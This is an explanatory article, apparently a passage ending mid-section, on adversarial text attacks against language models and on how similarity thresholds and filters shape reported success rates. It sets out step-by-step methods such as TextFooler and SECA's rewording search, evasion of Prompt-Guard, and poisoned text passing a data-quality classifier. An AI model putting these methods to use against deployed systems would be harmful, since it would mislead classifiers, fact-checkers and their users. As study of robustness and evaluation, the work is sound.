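# Adversarial text attacks that pass quality filters, and how thresholds decide their success rate

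## What counts as a successful attack on a text model

An adversarial text attack takes an input that a language model, called the victim model, handles correctly and rewrites it until the model gets it wrong. The altered input counts as an adversarial example if the correct answer should have stayed the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." When the attack changes "film" to "films", a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative switches its prediction, even though the reviewer's opinion is clearly the same in both versions.

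Attacks of this kind are older than today's language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists 2004 work on spam filters among the early cases. It classes them as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model without interfering with its training.

### Why a wrong answer is not enough

Much of the thinking about adversarial examples comes from image recognition. The documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library for running attacks on text models, gives a typical example in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*: a classifier recognises a photograph of a pig but, after someone adds a faint layer of noise, labels it an airliner. The two pictures look identical to a person, so nobody needs to argue that the correct label is still "pig".

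Text consists of separate characters and words, so a reader can notice any change to the wording, and a small change can reverse the meaning. If an attacker deletes "not" from a review, for example, the classifier should change its verdict. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the field, points out that an attack shows nothing if the "should-be" output, meaning the correct answer, changes along with the model's answer.

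The one real exception is the attack in *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), which changes the text's encoding by using invisible characters and letters from other alphabets that look the same on screen. One such change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could break most models. The paper's remedy is to clean the input before it reaches the model. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of tools that detect AI-written text, tests this kind of cleaning by standardising the characters and removing zero-width ones before running the detectors again. Such cleaning does not stop attacks that replace words with different ones.

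For attacks that change wording, researchers replace "indistinguishable" with "similar enough", but they disagree about what kind of similarity to require. TextAttack sorts attacks into those that aim for visual similarity, such as a few plausible typos, and those that aim for similar meaning, such as a paraphrase. To succeed, either kind of attack must make the model err and produce text that passes some set of tests.

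### The formal definition

Morris and colleagues write this down as follows. Let $F$ be the victim model and $x$ an input that it answers correctly. The attack turns $x$ into $x_{adv}$. A goal function $G(F, x_{adv})$ returns true if the attack has achieved what it set out to do. Each constraint $C_1, \dots, C_n$ compares the two texts and returns true or false. The attack succeeds when

$$G(F, x_{adv}) \land C_1(x, x_{adv}) \land \dots \land C_n(x, x_{adv}).$$

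An attack's goal depends on the task. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. An attack on a translation system might aim to change every word of the translation. *Beyond Global Scalars* counts a rewrite as successful if it fools at least one of several detectors, which is easier than fooling one detector chosen in advance.

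The constraints fall into four kinds. Morris and colleagues illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics.** The altered text must keep the meaning, so "a winter's day" fails. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct answer too, though there are exceptions. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and changes the right label.
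- **Grammaticality.** The attack must not introduce errors, so "Shall I compares thee" fails. This matters to someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker, since the essay still has to read as competent work.
- **Overlap.** The two texts must stay close character by character, for instance within a maximum number of edits. A version that ends in "5umm3r's day" after several other misspellings fails, even though a patient reader can still make it out. "Winter's" might well pass a loose limit of this kind, which is why overlap can't stand in for meaning.
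- **Non-suspicion.** The text must look as though nobody has tampered with it. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same thing, but it would stand out in a sonnet. The standard depends on the setting: a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

Researchers also use two broader terms, "valid" and "natural". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call an altered text valid if people see in it the same properties of interest as in the original, which in a classification task means the same label. They call it natural if people think a human wrote it. Other researchers call a text valid only if it keeps the whole meaning of the original. Changing "dreadful" to "mediocre" in a review can meet the first definition of "valid" but not the second, because the review stays negative but loses much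 of what the reviewer said.

Under the formal definition, an attack either meets each constraint or fails it, but most constraints are measured with a score. Researchers have to choose the threshold for passing, which the definition doesn't specify. Two teams can attack the same model with the same goal and constraints and still report very different success rates because one set a lower threshold.

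### Turning similarity into a number

Automated tests of meaning mostly work with vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into such a list, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

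$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per sentence, but the arithmetic is the same with two. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their similarity is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. That pair passes a threshold of 0.9 but fails one of 0.98. Many attacks use the same calculation on single words to choose supposed synonyms. Fluency tests use other scores, such as perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model.

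### Three things called a "filter"

Papers on text attacks use the word "filter" for tests applied at quite different points, and it matters which one a paper refers to.

A search-time constraint is part of the attack. If it rejects a candidate wording, the attack tries another. Researchers or human readers apply a post-hoc filter after the attack has finished by discarding some of the results, so the filter can only remove successes. The same threshold will usually lower an attack's success rate more when researchers apply it afterwards, because the attack can no longer search for a wording that passes.

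Many studies use both. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded users' questions so that a model would stop answering faithfully from a document it was given. Some of their attack methods go through thousands of candidates, and asking a language model about each one would have cost too much, so they used a cosine threshold during the search for those methods. At the final scoring they applied a stricter test to every attack. A model judge (a language model standing in for a human rater) had to find that the original and reworded questions each implied the other. They defined having the same meaning as this mutual entailment and used the cosine score as a proxy for it.

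The third sense of "filter" is an automated check in a deployed system, which attackers have to get past whether or not they designed the attack to do so. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) measures how one such filter, Prompt-Guard, affects attacks that use generated documents to block a retrieval system's answers. When Prompt-Guard screened the documents, the average success rate of TabooRAG fell from 66.2% to 62.1%, while that of Jamming Attack fell from 30.4% to 7.2%. TabooRAG's success rate was about twice Jamming Attack's without the filter and nearly nine times as high with it.

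Checks can apply to a model's output as well as its input. The four listed constraints all concern the input, but a model that writes free text has no label to compare, so researchers must also judge its output, if only to decide whether it erred. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses a guard model for this, a second model that rates each response as safe or unsafe. Sharma and colleagues check separately whether the new query means the same as the old one and whether the answer is faithful to the document. A deployed system may also screen outputs, in which case an attack that produces an obviously broken answer gains little.

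### Counting successes

In a hypothetical case, researchers run an attack on 1,000 texts, 900 of which the victim model classifies correctly before the attack. The attack flips the model's answer on 800 of those 900, and 240 of the 800 altered texts pass a later validity check.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attack success rate | 800 / 900 | 88.9% |
| Valid attack success rate | 240 / 900 | 26.7% |
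| After-attack accuracy, counting every flip | (900 − 800) / 1,000 | 10% |
| After-attack accuracy, counting only valid flips | (900 − 240) / 1,000 | 66% |

The success rates divide by 900 because there is no point in attacking a text the model already gets wrong. After-attack accuracy divides by all 1,000, so it also reflects the model's ordinary mistakes. TextAttack reports a real run in which the model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly and the attack flipped 128 of those, for a success rate of 81.5% and an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%.

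The same experiment can therefore be reported as accuracy falling to 10% or holding at 66%, and neither is simply the true figure. The 66% counts the 560 invalid flips as failed attacks. That is fair if the altered texts changed their correct label, since the model's new answer may be correct. If the texts only read awkwardly, the 66% overstates the model's robustness, because the model still got them wrong. And if the validity check came after the search, 26.7% may understate what the attack could do, since a search that rejected invalid candidates as it went might have found valid ones for some of those 560 texts.

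The gap in the invented case is small by published standards. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) built a benchmark by running many attacks and keeping only the examples that survived several rounds of checking. On a sentiment task, the word-substitution attack TextFooler had a raw success rate of 95.38% and a "curated" rate of 8.97%. The drop reflects more than loss of meaning. To survive, a word-level example also had to fool two models besides the one it was made for and change no more than 15% of the words. At least four of five human annotators then had to agree on its label, and that label had to match the original. Wang and colleagues report that the automatic steps removed around 60–80% of examples before any person read them.

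Smaller choices also affect the success rate. *PivotAttack* (2026) excludes inputs to which a large language model refused to respond. This is defensible, since a refusal is neither a right nor a wrong label, but it shrinks the denominator. If 50 of the 100 texts that withstood the attack in the invented case had been refusals, excluding them would raise the raw rate from 88.9% to 94.1%.

Many papers report similarity alongside the success rate without making it a condition of success. *RL-ATTACK* lists post-attack accuracy, the cosine similarity of the original and altered texts, and the share of words changed as separate measures. Readers can't determine from an average similarity how many individual attacks were valid. An average of 0.9 could mean that every text scored 0.9, or that half scored 1.0 and half 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.85, all the texts pass in the first case and only half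 in the second.

### When human readers matter

Which constraints are worth imposing depends on what the attacker wants. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes categories that range from attackers who may make only changes that no human can detect to attackers who may submit anything. In between are attackers who must preserve the content, produce something that looks genuine, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement. Morris and colleagues built on these categories. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system where an attack would have to be undetectable to humans and found no compelling example.

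Human readers matter most clearly in fake news and phishing, where the text has to get past an automated detector and then persuade a person. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an altered fake news item that evades detection partly by introducing names such as "Donald Hobo", but nobody is likely to believe the resulting story. A phishing email in strange English is also unlikely to persuade anyone. For attacks like these, a success rate calculated without considering readers overstates the threat.

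Sometimes the reader is on the attacker's side. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. The same goes for people who download a pirated book. The content must survive, but the tampering can be obvious. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues on similar grounds that security research should start from the goals of real attackers, and proposes a simple rule-based attack that meets those goals.

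Sometimes no person reads the text. Companies and researchers who assemble training data for language models use automated filters to decide which web pages to keep. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran one such quality classifier on Poison Fountain, a body of text meant to corrupt models that train on it. The classifier scored 42.6% of that text above its threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw web crawl. Data poisoning is different from the attacks defined above, but this result shows a setting where text only has to satisfy a program. An adversarial example aimed at such a pipeline does not need to seem natural to a person. Its correct label must still stay the same, because otherwise the model has not made a mistake.

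## How attacks produce wording that reads normally

An attack that changes wording needs a source of new words and a way to choose among them. Between 2018 and 2026, attacks moved from using lists of near-synonyms to using language models that rewrite whole sentences. Most still work in a loop in which they propose a wording, apply constraints to it, run it through the victim model, and use the output to decide what to try next.

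### TextFooler, one word at a time

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that later papers still use as a baseline. The attacker can't look inside the victim model, but can submit texts and read the predicted label and the model's confidence in it.

One example from Jin and colleagues is a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's label switched from negative to positive. They print only the two versions of the review, so the order of the steps and the confidence figures below are invented.

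TextFooler starts by ranking the words by importance. It deletes each one in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that the full review is negative, and 70% confident without "contrived". The importance score of "contrived" is then 0.25. If deleting "totally" lowers the confidence only to 85%, its score is 0.10. When a deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which ranks those words higher. It skips stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

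Next it searches for words to replace "contrived". It uses a word embedding, a table that gives each word in a vocabulary its own vector, and takes up to 50 words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the vector for "contrived". Ordinary embeddings give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, including opposites such as "good" and "bad", so Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms.

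The attack then uses a part-of-speech tagger to remove candidates that aren't the same part of speech as the original word. It puts each remaining candidate into the review, uses a sentence encoder to measure how similar the result is to the original review, and drops the candidate if the similarity falls below a threshold. It queries the victim model only with the candidates that pass both checks.

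If "engineered" lowers the classifier's confidence the most, from 95% to 75%, without changing its label, the attack keeps it and moves on to the next word. If "fully" then lowers the confidence to 58% and "circumstances" lowers it to 45%, the label changes to "positive" and the attack stops.

Let $F_Y(X)$ be the victim model's score for the correct label $Y$ on text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w_i}$ be $X$ without the word $w_i$.

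1. Compute the importance of each word, $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$, with the extra term if the deletion flips the prediction.
2. Remove stop words and sort the rest by importance.
3. For the next word on the list, fetch its 50 nearest neighbours and keep those with the same part of speech.
4. Substitute each candidate into the current text, discard those that fail the sentence-similarity threshold, and query the victim model on the others.
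5. If any candidate makes the model err, return the one whose text is most similar to the original.
6. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers $F_Y$ the most, provided it lowers it at all, and go back to step 3. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

Step 4 is ambiguous. Jin and colleagues write that they compare each candidate text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the text as altered so far. If the attack follows the pseudocode, each substitution could pass the threshold while the text drifts further from the original than the threshold seems to allow.

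On short film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and needed 166 queries per review on average. Most of the drop depended on choosing the right words to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The sentence check mattered less. Without it, accuracy fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and average similarity dropped from 0.65 to 0.58. One review compared a film to "a south of the border melrose place". The attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off. "Spot" is the better synonym, but *Melrose Place* is a television series, so even that substitution destroyed the reference.

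Jin and colleagues list other errors of this kind. In one text, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money", because "testify" is a synonym for another sense of "show". In another, "biking" became "motorcycle", because the tagger can label "biking" as a noun. They also note that replacing "kid" with "girl" would do no harm in a film review but could change the correct answer when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

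### Other searches and other sources of words

TextFooler is greedy, meaning it picks the best substitution for one word and never revisits it. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had earlier used a genetic algorithm, which works on many altered versions of the text at once. Their attack starts with 60 copies of the original and makes one substitution in each. For each substitution, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds the eight nearest words in an embedding. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, and picks the one that most raises the victim model's score for the wrong label.

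If none of the 60 versions fools the model, the attack creates a new generation. It keeps the best version unchanged. To make each of the others, it picks two parents from the current generation, with better-scoring versions more likely to be chosen. It builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, then makes one more substitution. The attack stops after 20 generations if no version has fooled the model.

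The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of reviews against a sentiment classifier, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Greedily repeating the substitution step without breeding succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. On a task with much shorter texts, about nine words each, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time. These rates already depend on a cut-off, because Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it had to change more than 20% of the words in a review, or 25% in the shorter texts. They note that a looser limit would raise the success rate and lower the quality.

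Both attacks need the victim model's confidence scores, but *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the predicted label. It replaces the words at 30% of the positions in the text with random synonyms until the model errs, which usually changes far more words than necessary. It then restores the original words one at a time, starting with those that restore the most similarity, as long as the model still errs. A genetic algorithm then improves the remaining substitutions.

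Other researchers changed the source of the candidate words. PWWS (Ren et al., 2019) takes them from a synonym dictionary, according to *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020). A dictionary identifies synonyms more reliably than an embedding does, but it doesn't indicate which sense fits a given sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the problem with "The restaurant service was poor", where "terrible" fits but "broke" doesn't, because "broke" is a synonym of "poor" only for people without money.

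Both of these 2020 papers use a masked language model, which has learned to fill in a blanked-out word from the words on either side. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, blanks out an important word, takes BERT's 50 most likely replacements, and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. It can also keep the original words and add a new one by inserting a blank next to a word and filling it.

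BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues, finds replacement words by giving BERT the complete sentence, with no word masked, and taking its predictions at each position. The original word therefore influences the suggestions. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", Li and colleagues point out, a model would have no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". One pass through BERT supplies the candidates for the whole text. The attack is also faster because it doesn't run a sentence encoder while generating the text.

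Li and colleagues compared three of these attacks on long film reviews, against a version of BERT that was 90.9% accurate beforehand:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 2,582 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 42.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 16.0 |

The genetic search figures come from only 50 reviews, compared with 1,000 for the other two attacks, but the smaller sample can't explain such a large difference in computation.

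### Why a word that fits can be the wrong word

A masked language model learns which words are likely in a given place, so the words it suggests tend to read fluently but can change the meaning. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was good", BERT may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad", which is grammatical and plausible in a restaurant review. Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For sentiment tasks, they removed antonyms with a dictionary but still concluded that some candidates were antonyms or unrelated words.

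Human ratings show that BAE's use of context made the writing more natural. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked annotators to score texts from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how likely they were to come from the original data. On two sets of reviews, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.17 and 3.41, while those from the version of BAE that only replaces words averaged 3.91 and 3.89. The original reviews scored 4.26 and 4.35. Using context improved the preservation of meaning less. Across three sets of reviews, annotators recovered the correct sentiment in 79–83% of TextFooler's texts and 84–85% of BAE's, against 90% or more of the originals.

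Li and colleagues asked people to label texts from BERT-Attack. On film reviews, human accuracy fell from 91% on the originals to 85% on the altered texts. On natural language inference, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. They suggest that the two sentences in a pair share many words, so changing a shared word makes the relation harder to judge. The drop on inference is hard to reconcile with their remark that the changes do not mislead human judges. One of their examples changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", which reads just as well but makes a different claim.

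Sentence encoders don't reliably detect unnatural wording or changes in meaning. When BAE both replaced and inserted words, its average similarity score was higher than when it only replaced them, but annotators generally rated the result as less natural and recovered the sentiment less often. Insertion keeps more of the original words, which probably helps the similarity score even when the added words change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as a reason not to rely on the encoder alone.

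### Turning constraints into penalties

The attacks above discard any candidate that fails a constraint. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) instead includes the constraints in the loss that the attack tries to minimise.

Guo and colleagues wanted to use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's output. Gradients work for pixels, which can change by tiny amounts, but not for words. Guo and colleagues therefore adjusted probabilities, which can also change by tiny amounts. Their table $\Theta$ contains a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary at each position in the text, and these scores determine each token's probability. If a position is 70% "worry" and 30% "hell", the model receives a blend of the two words' vectors in those proportions.

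The attack adjusts the table to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi \sim \tilde P_\Theta}\, \ell(\mathbf{e}(\tilde\pi), y; h) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \mathrm{NLL}_g(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, \rho_g(x, \tilde\pi).$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is a blended text sampled from the table, $\mathbf{e}(\tilde\pi)$ is the sequence of vectors that the victim model $h$ receives, and $y$ is the correct label. The three terms do the following work:

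- **The attack term**, $\ell$, is large while the victim model prefers the correct label. It reaches zero once some wrong label's score is ahead by a chosen margin.
- **The fluency term**, $\mathrm{NLL}_g$, is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model $g$. Improbable text gets a high value. Perplexity is the same quantity averaged per token and exponentiated.
- **The similarity term**, $\rho_g$, is one minus BERTScore. BERTScore matches each token of the original $x$ with the most similar token in the altered text, using vectors that take account of context, and gives rarer tokens more weight.

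The weights $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ determine how much one term can worsen in exchange for an improvement in another. Suppose a change lowers the attack term by 3, raises the similarity penalty $\rho_g$ by 0.1, and doesn't affect fluency. With a similarity weight of 20, the penalty adds 2 and the total falls by 1, so the change is worth making. With a weight of 50, the penalty adds 5 and the total rises by 2.

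A penalty, unlike a threshold, doesn't guarantee that any particular text will have a minimum similarity to the original. A large enough improvement in the attack term can outweigh a large loss of similarity. After adjusting the table, Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts from it and stopped at the first that fooled the model, which was their only check. They note that they could have added a strict filter at this stage.

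The attack reduced BERT's accuracy at sorting news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82. Because the table can produce any number of texts, Guo and colleagues could also build it using one model and test the texts on another. In those tests, a lower similarity weight led to more aggressive changes and needed fewer queries to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

In one of their examples, the original story reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey. Without the fluency term, the altered text contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the text had a "eurozone Union" approving "accession talks with Barcelona". Every word in the second version is real, and a reader would probably still classify the story as world news, so it may be valid in the sense of keeping its label, even though its meaning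 has changed.

Another example counts as a success in the reported rate, although the model may not have made an error. In an inference task, the first sentence referred to official criteria values for pesticides, "where available", and the second said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration of pesticide in water. The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the model's answer went from "contradiction" to "entailment". The altered sentence says that assigned values exist and vary, so "entailment" is at least a defensible answer and "contradiction" no longer is.

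### Rewriting the whole sentence

Substituting words keeps the sentence's structure. Later attacks use a language model to rewrite the whole sentence, which avoids most grammatical errors but makes it harder to tell whether the meaning has stayed the same.

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, designed such an attack to make language models answer ordinary questions wrongly. Their running example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", can be reworded as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" without changing the answer, 12. Changing the equation to 24 = 3p alters only one character, so most similarity measures would rate the new question as very close to the original, but its answer is 8. Liang and colleagues therefore require equivalence, with mutual entailment as one of its conditions, instead of a minimum similarity.

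They write the attack as a constrained search:

$$\max_{x}\ \log P_{\mathcal{T}}(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{SE}_{\mathcal{F}}(x, x_0) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ x \in \mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{P}}.$$

The original question is $x_0$ and the rewording is $x$. The victim model $\mathcal{T}$ chooses among four lettered options and explains its choice, and $y^*$ is the letter of the wrong option to which it assigns the highest probability. A second model, the checker $\mathcal{F}$, decides whether the two questions are equivalent. A third, the proposer $\mathcal{P}$, writes the rewordings, and $\mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of everything it writes. The last condition is meant to ensure coherence, but Liang and colleagues only assume that whatever the proposer writes is coherent, on the grounds that language models learn from human writing.

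In each round of the search, the proposer, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-Nano, writes several rewordings of each current candidate, using varied instructions so that they differ. The attack then measures how likely the victim model is to pick the wrong letter when given each rewording, and keeps those that beat the best so far. Only these go to the checker, the larger GPT-4.1-Mini, which costs more to run. The best of the approved rewordings become the candidates for the next round. The search ends when the wrong letter is likely enough or the rounds run out.

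The checker approves a rewording only if it meets all five criteria:

1. The two questions entail each other.
2. The rewording adds no information beyond the original question and the answer options.
3. It leaves out nothing essential.
4. It preserves the meaning.
5. It has the same correct answer, which the checker receives along with the questions.

Liang and colleagues tested the attack on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They used 347 questions in 16 subjects for which every victim model gave the correct letter the highest probability. A trial succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and a further model, GPT-4.1, judged its explanation to be false or unfaithful to the question. The reported rate is the share of questions on which at least one of 30 trials succeeded:

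| Victim model | Original question | Reworded by SECA | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.20% | 80.29% | 32.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.52% | 81.24% | 17.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.19% | 36.86% | 26.67 |

The first column of results shows that Llama-3-8B gave at least one wrong answer to nearly two thirds of the questions with their original wording. Best-of-30 scoring helps explain this, since a model that answers wrongly 5% of the time has about a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30 independent trials. The effect of the rewording is therefore the difference between the two columns, which is much smaller than the headline rate. The attack also raised error rates on GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano by at least 20 percentage points in most subjects, but by much less in a few that depend on recalling facts, such as law and philosophy. All three models are small or old by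 the standards of late 2026.

Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero for their attack, but this carries little information because they computed it with the same checker that had approved each rewording during the search. In a more useful test, they compared the checker with two human annotators on a sample of question pairs. The checker accepted every pair that either annotator considered equivalent. But it was too lenient, since one annotator agreed with only 77.4% of its approvals and the other with only 67.7%.

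Roughly a quarter to a third of the approved pairs in that sample failed a human check for equivalence. One can't simply reduce the success rates by that amount, since the sample may not resemble the successful attacks. If anything, the failure rate should be higher among successful attacks, because the search keeps the rewordings that most increase the chance of a wrong answer, and changing a question's meaning is a good way to get one. Liang and colleagues also found that the successful rewordings were generally longer than the originals and used a wider vocabulary.

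### Agents and reinforcement learning in 2026

SECA requires the probability that the victim model assigns to each answer, but many deployed systems return only a decision. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on fact-checking systems that search for evidence and then label a claim true or false. The attack receives only the label and is limited to ten attempts per claim.

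The attack uses two agents, both running on GPT-4o. The first rewrites the claim. Automated checks then compare the rewrite with the original using two similarity scores, and two model judges decide whether it keeps the core assertion and reads coherently. If the rewrite fails any of these checks, or the fact-checker still gets the claim right, the second agent uses the earlier attempts to revise the first agent's instructions. Improving the instructions, rather than the question itself as SECA does, lets the attack learn something about its target from very little feedback.

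On 500 political claims, the attack succeeded 19.95%, 30.35% and 40.34% of the time against three systems built on modern language models. Most of that came from the rewriting. Without the second agent, the rates were 14.55%, 20.11% and 35.92%. TextFooler and three similar attacks succeeded at most 3.90% of the time against the same systems, but the comparison isn't fair because they need confidence scores, so Bethany and colleagues had to run them on a stand-in model and rely on the results carrying over. A fourth, older system failed on 97.02% of claims. It finds evidence by matching keywords and often reported too little information to judge a reworded claim, which counted as a wrong answer.

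The successful rewrites were fluent by automated measures. Their average perplexity was between 73 and 111, depending on the system attacked, compared with 207 for the original claims, so a filter that rejects improbable text would be more likely to reject the originals. The rewrites were also 28–54% longer and raised the reading level from about eighth grade to college.

It is less certain that the rewrites kept the original meaning. They used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" much more often. Bethany and colleagues regard this as a change of style, but it can also change what a claim asserts. To take an invented example, a fact-checker could reasonably treat "the governor reportedly raised taxes" differently from "the governor raised taxes". Nobody rated the attack texts. The study's human judgments came from 200 other pairs, which the researchers used to set the similarity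 thresholds. The researchers also found that having a language model simplify each claim before checking it reduced the attacks' success rate by 40% to 65% in relative terms.

Reinforcement learning offers another way to adapt to a target. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains a small part of a BERT model to propose replacement tokens, and rewards it according to how the victim model reacts. The reward has two parts:

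$$r = \alpha \cdot r_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot r_{\text{sem}},$$

where $r_{\text{adv}}$ is the fall in the victim model's confidence in the correct label and $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the similarity of the two texts. This looks like Guo and colleagues' trade-off between attack and similarity. In the final experiments, however, $\alpha$ was 1, which gives similarity no weight at all. What holds the meaning in place is a limit of three changed tokens per text.

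The trained attack did well by the usual measures. On a natural language inference task, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.03% with 13 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 4.00% with 60. It changed 5.1% of the tokens, compared with TextFooler's 18.5%, and its average similarity was 0.65, compared with 0.45. Training explains part of the drop in accuracy, since the same attack with an untrained BERT left accuracy at 5.73%.

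The method does not constrain grammar, and its leading example replaces the full stop at the end of a sentence with the letter "g", so "people." becomes "peopleg". The meaning is still clear, but any reader or spelling checker would notice the error. An attack can therefore beat TextFooler on similarity and the number of changes while producing text that looks less like normal writing.

Older methods also remain in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for altered texts that get a wrong label while staying as similar to the original as possible. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used word swaps proposed by a masked language model to attack both the ranking models in search engines and the reward models that score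 answers during chatbot training. Their attack tests 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps, and it succeeds when an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller search budgets could make the models look more robust than they were.

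## How closeness in meaning is scored and where the cut-off is set

Attacks on text use four main measures of closeness in meaning. Counter-fitted word vectors compare one word with another and ignore the rest of the sentence. Sentence encoders and BERTScore compare longer passages. Mutual entailment, the strictest of the four, requires each text to imply the other. The first three produce a score, so researchers also have to choose a cut-off.

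### Comparing single words

Ordinary word embeddings often place opposites close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used embedding, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attack that took substitutes from that list could easily reverse the meaning of a review.

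Counter-fitting is a way of adjusting a finished embedding with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let the distance between two words be one minus the cosine of their vectors, written $d$ before the adjustment and $d'$ after it. The procedure moves the vectors to minimise

$$k_1 \sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d') \;+\; k_2 \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d' \;+\; k_3 \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d' - d).$$

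The antonym term pushes the vectors of antonyms apart until they are at least at right angles, and the synonym term pulls the vectors of synonyms together. The neighbour term penalises drift between words that were originally close, which preserves most of what the embedding learned from ordinary text. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight and used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs.

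After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites were gone, although "afford" is not a synonym. For the vectors that TextFooler uses, counter-fitting raised the correlation with a human similarity ranking of word pairs from 0.69 to 0.74, compared with an average of 0.78 for individual annotators. Some bad errors remained, such as the high similarity between "groom" and "bride".

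Each word still has only one vector, so the cosine between "poor" and "broke" is the same whether the sentence is about finances or restaurant service.

### Comparing whole sentences

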